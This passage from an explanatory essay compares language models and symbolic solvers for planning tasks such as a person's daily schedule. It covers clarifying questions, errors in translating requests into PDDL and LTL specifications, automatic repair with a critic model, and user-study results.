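Models also tend not to ask about visual style, even though those requirements are the hardest for them to guess. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models interviewed simulated users to find out what they wanted from a piece of software. The models uncovered a moderate share of the requirements about content and interaction, but almost every model uncovered less than 1% of those about visual style.

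Training can improve the questions. Li, Wu and Meng reward a question according to how much the user's reply helps a second, fixed model predict the correct answer:

gain = log P(answer | request, reply) − log P(answer | request).

A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80% is worth a reward of 2 bits, and an irrelevant reply is worth nothing. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask relevant questions, and found that it solved more tasks and that the gains carried over between programming and databases.

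After a user clarifies an ambiguous request, the model still has to use the clarification. In Chen and colleagues' travel conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded correctly to 77% of the ambiguous requests in one group of scenarios. After the user clarified, its revised plans scored only 72% on making the changes the user wanted.

### What a question costs

*LHAW* (2026) recommends asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption. If a guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, then asking is worthwhile when

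(1 − p) · L > c.

Suppose it takes Marta half a minute to answer a question. There is a 70% chance that a morning run suits her, and moving it would take her a minute if it doesn't. Guessing would take up 0.3 minutes of her time on average, less than answering a question would, so the planner should guess. Her meeting is 95% likely to be online, but if the planner wrongly assumes that it is, she will be 40 minutes late. Guessing here would lose her two minutes on average, so the planner should ask.

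This calculation assumes that she can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions about programming tasks, notes that users can't answer some questions, and that excess questions waste effort and can add irrelevant information to the model's instructions.

A less obvious drawback is that people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed the answers. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that stayed on the screen. For example, one recommendation was to install a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

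| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

When the assistant asked questions, people accepted more of its correct recommendations and were more satisfied, but they also accepted more of the faulty ones. This second effect was stronger when the fault lay in something the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. If a planner asks Marta whether she wants to run in the park or by the river, she may be less likely to notice that it has scheduled the run during her meeting.

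### Noticing a wrong guess

A solver reports a contradiction like the one in Marta's limits on lunch, but a language model gives no warning when it guesses wrong. The plan looks complete and doesn't show which times she gave and which the model made up. A solver also gives no warning when a formal specification leaves something out, but anyone who can read the specification can see what it requires, whereas a language model's assumptions may not appear anywhere.

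Checking the details of an answer may not reveal that it addresses a slightly different question from the one the user meant. When Wen and colleagues removed information from a question, the agents' reports matched what the user wanted less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. The agents usually gave no sign that anything was missing.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect. Users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. Those who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than did those who hadn't, so Marta may learn to check the hours after a wasted trip to a closed post office. These findings are based on users' opinions, not measurements of what they notice.

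People usually reply that the user can look at a draft. Marta would immediately spot lunch at 8:30 and could move it with one sentence, which is much easier than anticipating every mistake. The simulated travellers in the previous section also revealed more of their requirements when they saw plans than when they answered questions.

How cheap this is depends on how often people notice. If Marta spots a wrong guess with probability d and fixes it at a cost of f, and otherwise suffers the full cost F, then a wrong guess costs

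L = d · f + (1 − d) · F.

For the meeting that may not be online, f = 1 minute and F = 40 minutes. If she notices the mistake 90% of the time, L is about 5 minutes. With a 5% chance of error, she loses about 15 seconds on average to the guess, so a draft is better than a question. If she notices only half the time, L is about 20 minutes and the average loss rises to a minute, so the planner should ask.

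The lower figure may be closer to the truth. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered no questions later said they had noticed the specific fault in 50% of the faulty recommendations, but their requests for changes described it in only 38%. They had the requirements in front of them, whereas nobody has a list of the requirements they forgot to state. But the scenarios weren't their own, and Marta will probably check a plan for her own day more carefully.

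A planner can make its guesses easier to notice by listing them, for example by writing "I assumed that the meeting is online" under the agenda. Wen and colleagues found that research agents stated assumptions more often than they asked questions. In three of four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't recognised that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the question was especially unclear. Nobody could reply to the assumptions, so the experiment didn't test their main advantage, which is that the user can correct them.

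Correcting an assumption takes little work for a short agenda and more for a long report, because the agent may have to repeat its research. It also takes more work once the plan is no longer a draft. If the agent has already emailed Marta's colleagues to say that she will join online, she has to write to them again.

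## Where correctness is lost between a request and a plan

A plan can also break a requirement that Marta stated clearly, either because the planner misinterpreted her words or because it failed to find a plan that fits them. Researchers can separate interpretation errors from search errors by giving the language model only one of the two steps. If the problem is already in a formal language, the model has little to interpret, so most of its failures are search errors. If the model only writes the formal specification and a solver does the planning, most of the failures are interpretation errors.

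### Search without interpretation

For several years, studies concluded that language models couldn't plan. Corrêa and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their comparison, where Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best classical planner. They first posted it in November 2025 and have since revised it. Their tasks are also much harder than the older ones. PlanBench, a common earlier test, has at most five blocks to stack in each problem, while the new tasks have up to 477.

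The 360 tasks come from eight domains, such as moving passengers by elevator, painting floor tiles and pushing boxes onto marked squares. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. Its instructions contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. In a second version of the tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. Classical planners don't use the meaning of names, so the change doesn't affect them.

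| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two oldest models scored in line with the earlier studies. The newer ones do best on tasks that repeat the same few steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 31 for the best classical planner. Gemini solved only 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34.

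Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Marta's day has only four items, so if a current model puts her meeting at 10:30, the difficulty of the search is probably not the reason.

When random names replaced the meaningful ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer, so the models use the meaning of words when they plan. Familiarity with the domains doesn't explain Gemini's result. Gemini often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, and its training data may have included similar tasks, but its net loss was seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four.

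DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory, while the classical planners need 8 gigabytes, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that it uses orders of magnitude more energy. The scores also don't cover optimal planning, where the classical planners still perform better.

### The effect of one added sentence

Corrêa and colleagues' tasks contain no sentence that a model could misread. Huang and colleagues added one to each problem in their benchmark, CoPE. It has two simple domains: in BlocksWorld a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and in CoinCollector a player walks through up to 11 rooms to find a coin. For each domain, three annotators wrote 100 constraints in English, averaging 16 words, and a correct formal version of each. The constraints are of four types:

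| Type | What it changes | Example from BlocksWorld | A similar request from Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The starting situation | All three blocks start on the table | The parcel is at the other post office |
| Goal | What the plan must achieve | All three blocks end up on the table | I also want to call my sister |
| Action | Which actions may occur, and in what order | Yellow must move immediately after red | I take my tablet immediately after breakfast |
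| State | Which situations may occur on the way | No stack may be more than one block high | I never carry the parcel while running |

The models wrote either a plan directly or a formal specification for a solver. The specification was in PDDL, PDDL3, linear temporal logic (LTL), or code for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a mixture of logic and arithmetic. Huang and colleagues then checked the resulting plan against the correct formal version. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct plans without the added sentence, then the percentage with it. These results involve no error correction.

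| Domain and method | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, direct plan | 98 → 59 | 91 → 54 | 92 → 48 | 61 → 28 |
| Blocks, PDDL | 97 → 60 | 69 → 40 | 65 → 39 | 16 → 16 |
| Blocks, PDDL3 | 95 → 58 | 61 → 29 | 71 → 39 | 35 → 12 |
| Blocks, SMT | 42 → 24 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 0 → 1 |
| Coins, direct plan | 93 → 57 | 89 → 49 | 84 → 48 | 96 → 52 |
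| Coins, PDDL | 90 → 52 | 65 → 26 | 52 → 23 | 45 → 20 |
| Coins, PDDL3 | 93 → 48 | 54 → 21 | 50 → 24 | 24 → 8 |
| Coins, SMT | 75 → 40 | 45 → 23 | 36 → 24 | 29 → 18 |
| Coins, LTL | 97 → 36 | 100 → 44 | 95 → 35 | 0 → 7 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint cuts most of these scores by 40 to 60%. For the translations, the cause must be mainly misreading. Gemini's PDDL files led to a correct plan for 97% of the block puzzles without the constraint and 60% with it. The solver was the same and the puzzles were small, so nearly all of the 37 lost points come from translating the constraint into PDDL. Direct planning fell by about as much, from 98% to 59%. Misreading may be the main cause there too, but a constraint can also make the search harder, for instance by requiring six actions instead of four.

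The choice of formal language also matters. Huang and colleagues think PDDL did better than SMT code because PDDL is closer to the way people describe planning problems. PDDL3 has a special syntax for constraints on states, yet it did worst on those constraints. They suggest models have seen too little PDDL3 in training. LTL had some of the best scores without constraints, but its scores also dropped among the most when constraints were added. The LTL tests left out initial constraints, so they aren't fully comparable with the others. Huang and colleagues consider LTL suitable only for domains with simple actions.

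When Gemini, the strongest model, first wrote the PDDL without the constraint and then edited it, its score on constrained block puzzles rose from 60% to 74%, compared with 59% for direct planning. In the coin domain, this procedure gave 57%, the same as direct planning.

Huang and colleagues also made the block puzzles harder, either by using 50 blocks or by replacing all the names with meaningless ones. These are Gemini's scores:

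| Puzzles | Direct plan | PDDL, then edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 → 59 | 97 → 74 |
| 50 blocks | 97 → 42 | 71 → 43 |
| Meaningless names | 88 → 25 | 100 → 55 |

With meaningless names and no constraint, translation was perfect, because a solver doesn't use the meanings of names. DeepSeek-V3.2's translations improved from 65% with familiar names to 100%, perhaps because familiar words had led it to write the usual version of the puzzle instead of the one it was given. But adding the constraint sentence still lowered Gemini's translation score by 45 points, so a solver that works with any names doesn't help the model interpret the constraint.

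### A wrong formula that passes every check

A constraint may require changes in several places. In one of the coin problems, the player starts in a kitchen with a corridor to the west and a pantry, where the coin is, to the east. Without a constraint, the plan is to go east and take the coin. The added sentence requires the player to visit the corridor before the pantry. In LTL, one short formula is enough:

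¬pantry U corridor.

The correct PDDL version needs three new predicates, a new precondition for moving and a new effect of moving. If the model leaves out the effect, which records that the player has been in the corridor, the pantry stays off limits permanently and the solver finds no plan. If the model leaves out the precondition instead, nothing keeps the player out of the pantry, so the solver returns the original two-action plan and reports success.

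Users often notice an error that makes a specification too strict, because the solver finds no plan or only a strange one. But they usually miss an error that makes it too loose, because the specification still allows every plan they wanted, along with some they didn't.

One wrong operator is enough to make a specification too loose. Take the rule that the yellow block must move immediately after the red one, and treat each move as a single instant. The correct formula is

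□(red → ○yellow),

which means that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block moves at the next instant. Suppose a model writes "eventually" instead of "next":

□(red → ◇yellow).

At the start, the red block stands on the blue one and the yellow block is beside them. The goal is to have blue on red. Here are two plans that reach it:

| Instant | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red moves to the table | Red moves to the table |
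| 1 | Arm lifts yellow and puts it back | Blue moves onto red |
| 2 | Blue moves onto red | Arm lifts yellow and puts it back |
| With "next" | accepted | rejected |
| With "eventually" | accepted | accepted |

In plan B, the red block moves at instant 0 and the blue block at instant 1, so ○yellow is false at instant 0 and the plan violates the correct formula. But the yellow block moves at instant 2, so ◇yellow is true at instant 0, the only instant when the red block moves. The plan therefore satisfies the wrong formula even though it breaks the user's rule.

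A syntax check can't detect the mistake, because ○ and ◇ follow the same grammar. The solver finds a plan, so it reports no problem. A validator that checks plan B against the wrong formula accepts it. Asking for the shortest plan doesn't help either, because both plans have three moves.

Testing the formula on a plan can expose this error only if the plan is a bad one. Anything that happens at the next instant also happens eventually, so every plan that satisfies the correct formula, including plan A, also satisfies the wrong one. In Marta's case, the wrong formula would let a planner schedule her after-breakfast tablet at bedtime.

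A wrong formula can also produce a correct plan by luck. If the solver chooses between plans A and B at random, it returns the right one half the time, and a test that checks only the plan then counts the translation as correct. Huang and colleagues looked for such cases in 20 samples and found none. This is reassuring but not conclusive. If 10% of the apparent successes were lucky, a sample of 20 would still have a 12% chance of containing none.

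Even "immediately after" doesn't always mean a single "next". The LTL formulas for the coin domain describe situations, so they express picking up the coin as not having it now and having it at the next instant. If the player must go to the hall right after picking it up, the formula is

□((¬coin ∧ ○coin) → ○○hall).

With only one ○ before "hall", the player would have to be in the hall at the moment they first have the coin, which is impossible if the coin is in the pantry. Huang and colleagues put a warning about this in the models' instructions.

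### Translating a whole problem or only a goal

A more direct test compares the specification itself with a correct one. This is difficult because many different specifications can describe the same problem. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that does this for three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The program turns each specification into a graph whose nodes are the objects and the facts about them. It adds facts that the goal implies but doesn't state. For example, if there are only two blocks and A must end up on B, then B must be on the table. It then checks whether the objects in the two specifications can be paired so that the graphs match.

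Language models performed poorly at direct planning at the time, and translating requests into formal specifications looked like a better use for them. Of GPT-4o's specifications, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A solver would have returned plans for nearly all of them, and about three-quarters of those plans would have been based on a specification of the wrong problem. The highest share of correct specifications, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on examples of the task.

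Some of these failures were less serious than they seem. Two of the domains don't divide objects into types, but the models kept adding types, as many published versions of the same puzzles do. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, so many of the files may have described the right situation in the wrong version of the language.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, reported much higher scores. They work for a company that uses planning to test video games, and they collected 90 test goals, such as reloading a gun after firing it, from its employees. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the files. Six models from 2025 translated between 92% (GPT-4.1) and 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the goals correctly.

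The main reason for the gap is how much the model has to write. In Planetarium, it writes all the objects, the complete starting situation and the goal, and about 80% of the problems contain more than 40 facts. In the video-game test, the model writes only the goal. The company's engineers supply the rules and objects, and software can read the starting situation from the game.

The same small error rate per fact can produce very different success rates in the two tests. If a model gets each fact right with an independent probability of 97.3%, it gets a goal with three facts right 92% of the time, but a problem with 50 facts only 25%. Real errors aren't independent, since adding types spoils a whole file at once, but the calculation shows that the two results don't require very different levels of skill.

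The scoring also differed. Half of the 90 goals were impossible to express with the files supplied, so the correct response was to decline. Balyo and colleagues counted any refusal of these goals as correct, without checking the explanation. They had also improved their instructions by trial and error. Earlier versions listed all the starting facts, which lowered accuracy when the list was long, and lacked examples of goals that PDDL can't express.

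Writing a formula for one of the impossible goals was the most common mistake, accounting for 18 of the roughly 33 errors the six models made. One such goal was to eliminate an opponent with a shotgun, which the game's files provide no way to state. If a model writes a formula that only requires eliminating the opponent, the solver may use a pistol and report success. Marta's "relaxing" has no predicate either. If a model drops the word instead of reporting that it can't translate it, the specification still looks complete.

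### Newer scores and the wording of requests

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of one of the models in the video-game test, on 60 Planetarium problems and on AutoPlanBench, whose descriptions come from templates that put each formal fact into words. The figures below cover the same three domains. Each specification went through a series of automatic checks, and the model had up to two chances to correct it. The last column shows how many specifications had the same meaning as the correct one.

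| Test | Passed the automatic checks | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 50% | 27% |
| Planetarium, with a worked example | 58% | 42% |
| AutoPlanBench | 77% | 84% |
| AutoPlanBench, with a worked example | 75% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 mini's 27% is close to GPT-4o's earlier score, while the full GPT-4.1 reached 92% on the video-game goals. The task probably explains most of that gap, though the two models also differ in size. Rosa and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The automatic checks again often accepted the models' specifications, but agreement with the correct specifications varied more.

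The wording of a description also affects how well a model translates it. Planetarium may describe all the blocks as being in one tower, which leaves the model to work out which block is on which, whereas AutoPlanBench lists each fact. The same model did three times as well with AutoPlanBench's descriptions, although the problems also differed. Huang and Zhang (2025) likewise found in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* that translations got worse as the descriptions sounded more natural.

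Even tests in plain language often stay close to the formal version. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the agents never see the PDDL used to check their plans. But their instructions keep the exact name of every object and action, and one rule is that a server's load "must be strictly less than its capacity". Marta's request is closer in style to the video-game goals, but nobody has prepared a model of her day for it to refer to.

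Writing the domain file, which defines the predicates and actions, is another source of error. Planetarium doesn't measure this error because, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, Planetarium supplies the file for every problem. Without one, the language model must also decide what an action requires and what it changes.

These differences make it hard to give a single figure for how well language models translate. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and called specification the bottleneck in guaranteeing that AI agents act safely, citing Planetarium's 24.8% and 34.2%. They give seven of their nine main claims their lowest certainty rating. The newer results support the narrower conclusion that current models can usually translate a short goal into a vocabulary prepared by an expert, but are much less reliable when they have to write out a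 whole situation or change the rules to fit an unusual request.

### What checks and repairs can correct

Many systems try to fix a faulty specification automatically. They run it through a parser and a solver, send any error messages back to the model and ask for a corrected version. This works best for errors that leave the solver without a plan. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a delivery problem in which the model omits the fact that a road connects two places. The syntax is correct, but no truck can move. The solver's failure helps locate the omission, and adding that one fact fixes it.

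Such repairs may add little once a model is good at the task. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on examples of correct translations. The share of its valid files that a solver could solve rose from 10% to 80%. Repairing the remaining failures added less than one percentage point.

Error messages can't reveal a specification that is too loose, so Rosa and colleagues added a second language model as a critic. It compared each specification with the original description and listed any differences. To find out how reliable the critic was, they judged 24 specifications themselves:

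| | Critic accepted | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the description | 9 | 8 |
| Not faithful | 3 | 4 |

The critic agreed with them in 13 of the 24 cases, barely more than the 12 expected by chance. The sample was small, and the critic was GPT-4.1 mini, the same model that wrote the specifications. A stronger critic might do better.

Repair can make a specification worse when the critic is unreliable, because the model changes a faithful specification if the critic rejects it. In three further AutoPlanBench domains, repair raised the share of specifications that passed all the checks from 40% to 42%, but the share that exactly matched the correct version fell from 67% to 57%. On Planetarium, repair raised the share that were correct from 18% to 27%, but the share that passed rose more, from 33% to 50%. At least 46% of the specifications that passed after repair still had the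 wrong meaning.

The gap was widest for problems involving times and quantities, which resemble Marta's schedule more than block-stacking problems do. With one worked example, 73% of these specifications passed the checks, but only 7% matched the correct version. Rosa and colleagues used a strict comparison, so a specification that failed it could still have been usable. But typical errors included leaving out starting quantities or the measure that the plan should minimise. Without that measure, a solver can still find a plan, but not necessarily the one the user would prefer.

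Comparing a specification with one correct version also assumes that the request has only one meaning. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) describes a request to put new books on shelves. One expert might take this to mean using any free space, while another might sort the books by subject. In the paper's system, several copies of a language model each define every action, and the program combines these definitions into sets. With ten definitions for each of four actions, there are 10,000 possible sets.

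A solver can discard the sets of definitions that lead to no plan. Under the assumptions of *Planning in the Dark*, producing many versions of the definitions raises the chance of getting at least one workable set from under 0.0001% to over 95%. A workable set may still be wrong, so the system also scores how closely each definition resembles the original description and uses the scores to rank the resulting plans. This preserves several readings of the request and lets the user choose between plans instead of formulas. In an earlier study that Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn cite, an expert needed 59 rounds of corrections to fix the definitions for a single domain.

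### Direct and solver-backed planning for travel

Jiang and colleagues compared the two routes in three domains: Logistics, where trucks and aircraft deliver packages; Zenotravel, where aircraft carry passengers between cities and use fuel; and a version of the block puzzles with misleading names. Their system combined the trained Llama model with a solver, while the other models wrote plans directly.

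| System | Logistics | Zenotravel | Disguised blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, direct | 42% | 64% | 6% |
| Claude 4.6, direct | 56% | 98% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 57% | 99% | 43% |
| GLM-5, direct | 23% | 76% | 82% |
| Small Llama model with a solver | 78% | 99% | 87% |

A small model with a solver did at least as well as much larger models without one, but the comparison favours the small model. It had trained on problems from the first two domains, and Jiang and colleagues count a specification as successful if the solver finds a plan, which doesn't prove that the specification was right. That criterion probably made little difference in Logistics, because about 82% of the outcomes agreed with those for the correct specification. GPT-5.2's 6% is also surprisingly low, given that GPT-5 solved 12 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 block problems with random names, many of them far larger.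 The test setup evidently affects the result as much as the choice of model does.

In Zenotravel, the best direct planners were within about a point of the solver-backed system. But Zenotravel problems give all the passengers, cities and fuel levels, and they don't include preferences such as avoiding tight connections. Real travel requests leave much more to interpretation. In Chen and colleagues' travel conversations, even the best model did much worse on comfort and pace than on the requirements the traveller had stated.

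A solver could help with the stated requirements by guaranteeing that the total stays within the budget and that no two bookings overlap, as long as the translation states those limits correctly. Rosa and colleagues cite work by Hao and colleagues (2024) in which models combined with such solvers planned more reliably than models alone. But a solver can't help with pace until someone decides what a comfortable pace means in hours and kilometres. Such decisions matter a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' test, adding one correct trade-off to the specification helped the simulated travellers far more than adding all their stated preferences had.

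## A solver and a language model compared on planning a person's day

Li and colleagues tested solvers and language models on days much like Marta's, and asked the people they were planning for whether they liked the results. The 2023 study, from a research group at Meta, used OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. But few other experiments have measured correctness, common sense and users' opinions together. Li and colleagues conclude that people preferred the language model because it can handle vague requests, though their data support the preference more strongly than their explanation for it.

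### Four planners for the same list of events

All the planners start from a list of events with constraints, such as "lunch: after work, before 14:00".

*LLMPlan* puts this list into a prompt for a language model, with an instruction to satisfy as many constraints as possible and one example of a list with its plan. No plan could satisfy every constraint in the example list, which requires dinner after 6 p.m., then reading, then a paper review, then a company meeting in the daytime. The example plan puts the review in the morning, the meeting at 2 p.m. and the reading in the evening. It breaks the rule that reading comes before the review in order to keep the day sensible, and the model may have learned to do the same.

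*SymPlan* is the solver described earlier, which looks for the agenda that ends earliest.

The other two planners are hybrids. In *LLMPlan with self-reflection*, ordinary software checks the model's agenda for missing events, overlaps and broken constraints. It sends the model a list of the faults and prompts it for a new plan, repeating this until no faults remain or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The system then returns the agenda with the fewest faults. In one printed example, the software found four faults. The model's next attempt corrected three but left dinner at 20:30, after its 20:00 limit.

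*SymPlan+* prompts GPT-3.5 for the usual hours of any event whose timing the user hasn't completely fixed. For "write my paper", the model returned a start after 13:00 and an end before 17:00. SymPlan+ adds these hours to the user's constraints unless they conflict, and then runs the solver.

### Test days and scores

Li and colleagues tested the planners on 140 days. For 100 of these, they surveyed four people about their plans and had ChatGPT generate similar examples. Each artificial person got two to-dos, a set of daily habits, and three calendar entries at random times between 9:00 and 17:00. These 100 days averaged about ten events and 21 constraints. The other 40 days came from participants in the user study and were simpler, with about six events and ten constraints each.

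The correctness score is the average of five percentages: the share of events that appear in the plan, the share that don't overlap, and the shares of duration, order and start or end constraints that the plan satisfies. The commonsense score is the average of two violation rates, one for Li and colleagues' expectations about when events happen and one for their expectations about how long events last.

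| Planner | Correctness, real users | Commonsense violations, real users | Correctness, synthetic | Commonsense violations, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 13.2% | 92.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4 with self-reflection | 95.5% | 14.1% | 97.1% | 12.8% |
| SymPlan | 98.1% | 24.6% | 99.1% | 29.4% |
| SymPlan+ | 97.3% | 15.7% | 98.8% | 19.1% |

On real users' days, SymPlan was 2.6 points more correct than GPT-4 with self-reflection, but it violated common sense 1.7 times as often.

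The language model has a weakness that is hard to see in the averages. GPT-4 with self-reflection left out 11% of real users' events, while SymPlan left out 1%. If events are left out independently at these rates, only about 53% of GPT-4's agendas would include all of a user's events, compared with 94% of the solver's. The true figure for GPT-4 may be higher, because the models sometimes renamed or merged events and the scoring may have counted these as missing.

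Leaving events out can also improve the other scores, since a missing event can't overlap anything or last too long. The smallest GPT-3 model included only 22% of real users' events, but none of them overlapped, and it had the lowest rate of unusual durations of any planner.

In a later calendar test, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that most models satisfied at least 70% of a problem's constraints on average, but models without extended reasoning couldn't reliably satisfy all of them. Reasoning models did much better.

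### Why the solver served dinner at 10:30 in the morning

Li and colleagues print three agendas for one of the artificial people. These are seven of the ten events:

| Event | Stated constraints | SymPlan | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | After run, before 8:30 | 7:30–8:00 | 7:00–8:00 | 7:00–8:00 |
| Work | After breakfast, before 12:00 | 8:00–8:30 | 8:00–12:00 | 10:00–12:00 |
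| Conflict Resolution Meeting | 9:00–10:00 | 9:00–10:00 | missing | 9:00–10:00 |
| Project Update | 12:00–13:00 | 12:00–13:00 | 12:00–13:00 | 12:00–13:00 |
| Lunch | After work, before 14:00 | 8:30–9:00 | 13:00–14:00 | 13:00–14:00 |
| Meditation | After work, before dinner, under 15 minutes | 10:00–10:30 | 14:00–14:15 | 17:30–17:45 |
| Dinner | After meditation, before 19:30 | 10:30–11:00 | 19:15–20:30 | 18:00–19:30 |

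SymPlan's agenda satisfies every constraint in the table except the one on meditation, which runs too long. Its ten events fill the time from 7:00 to 13:30 without a gap. The solver minimizes the end time of the last event, and a half-hour dinner at 18:00 would push that back five hours, to 18:30. The same objective explains why work lasts only half an hour.

GPT-4's first agenda looks much more natural, but anyone who followed it would miss a meeting with colleagues. It also extends dinner an hour past its limit and adds two hours of "free time" that nobody requested. After feedback from the checking software, GPT-4 restores the meeting and moves dinner.

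Li and colleagues could have given the solver a different objective. Google Research's *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* describes a travel feature in which a language model drafts an itinerary and an algorithm then adjusts it. The algorithm accounts for travel times and opening hours and favors itineraries close to the draft. With this kind of objective, a dinner the model had put at 19:00 would stay in the evening unless another constraint forced it to move.

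Language models can favour early times too. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six models meeting-scheduling problems with several valid answers and didn't ask for the earliest one. Five of the six still tended to choose the earliest possible time. This preference is fairly harmless in a meeting scheduler because every option falls within working hours.

### Where SymPlan+ got its common sense

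SymPlan+ has the same solver and objective as SymPlan, so comparing the two shows how much the missing information mattered. These are the rates of commonsense violations, split by type:

| Planner | Hours, real users | Durations, real users | Hours, synthetic | Durations, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with self-reflection | 17.7% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| SymPlan | 35.8% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 24.4% |
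| SymPlan+ | 15.7% | 15.7% | 12.3% | 25.9% |

With GPT-3.5's suggestions, the solver put events at odd hours less often than GPT-4 with self-reflection did, on both sets of days. It did worse only on durations, and the difference was larger on the synthetic days. SymPlan+ prompts GPT-3.5 for when an event usually starts and ends, but not for how long it lasts. If the range for "write my paper" is 13:00 to 17:00, the solver can still schedule it for only half an hour. Prompting for durations too might have removed much of the gap, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

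On real users' days, applying GPT-3.5's common sense through the solver, as SymPlan+ does, led to an average violation rate of 16%, compared with 20% when GPT-3.5 wrote the agendas itself. On the synthetic days, SymPlan+ did worse, at 19% compared with 17%, again because of durations.

### Self-reflection depends on formal constraints

Li and colleagues report that, with self-reflection, their language-model planner comes within 2% of the solver's correctness on the synthetic days. They write that it does this "despite no formal specification of constraints", but the software that finds the faults for self-reflection needs the constraints in a fixed notation, just as the solver does. Without that software, GPT-4 was 6.6 points behind SymPlan on the synthetic days and 4.6 points behind on real users' days.

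More than half of the improvement on the synthetic days came from constraints on start and end times. GPT-4 satisfied 85% of these constraints on its own and 98% after feedback. The feedback had little effect on common sense, because the software checks only what the user stated.

The 95.5% is a score for a language model combined with a formal specification, although the name "self-reflection" suggests that the model finds its own mistakes. Other studies have had little success with models correcting themselves. *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), which tested models on trips, meetings and calendars, found that self-correction didn't improve their performance. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models that criticised their own plans sometimes made them worse, and the gains came from a reliable external checker.

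### How 40 users voted

The participants in the user study were designers, engineers and researchers. In a session of about 15 minutes, each entered a list of events and looked at agendas from LLMPlan and SymPlan+. They then asked for changes through a chatbot and said whether they liked the final plans.

LLMPlan adds each message to its prompt. SymPlan+ needs another program, an *extractor*, to turn the message into constraints. For example, the extractor should turn "lunch should start at noon and be at least 30 minutes" into "starts at 12:00, >30 minutes".

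In the 40 valid sessions, LLMPlan received 31 positive votes out of 44 (70.5%) and SymPlan+ received 17 out of 42 (40.5%). If all the votes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.705 × 0.295 / 44 + 0.405 × 0.595 / 42) ≈ 0.10.

The 95% confidence interval for the 30-point difference then runs from about 10 to 50 points.

The votes aren't independent, since the same people judged both planners and some voted more than once. A proper analysis would compare each person's two votes, but Li and colleagues publish only totals. Their table also has a column headed "Both", with 11 positive and 9 negative votes, which they don't explain. If it counts the users who gave the two planners the same verdict, the totals fit 40 pairs of votes:

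| | Liked SymPlan+ | Disliked SymPlan+ |
|---|---|---|
| Liked LLMPlan | 11 | 16 |
| Disliked LLMPlan | 4 | 9 |

Six positive votes are left over, four for LLMPlan and two for SymPlan+. On this reading, 20 users liked only one planner, and 16 of them liked the language model. If users had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. The interval for the difference is still about 10 to 50 points.

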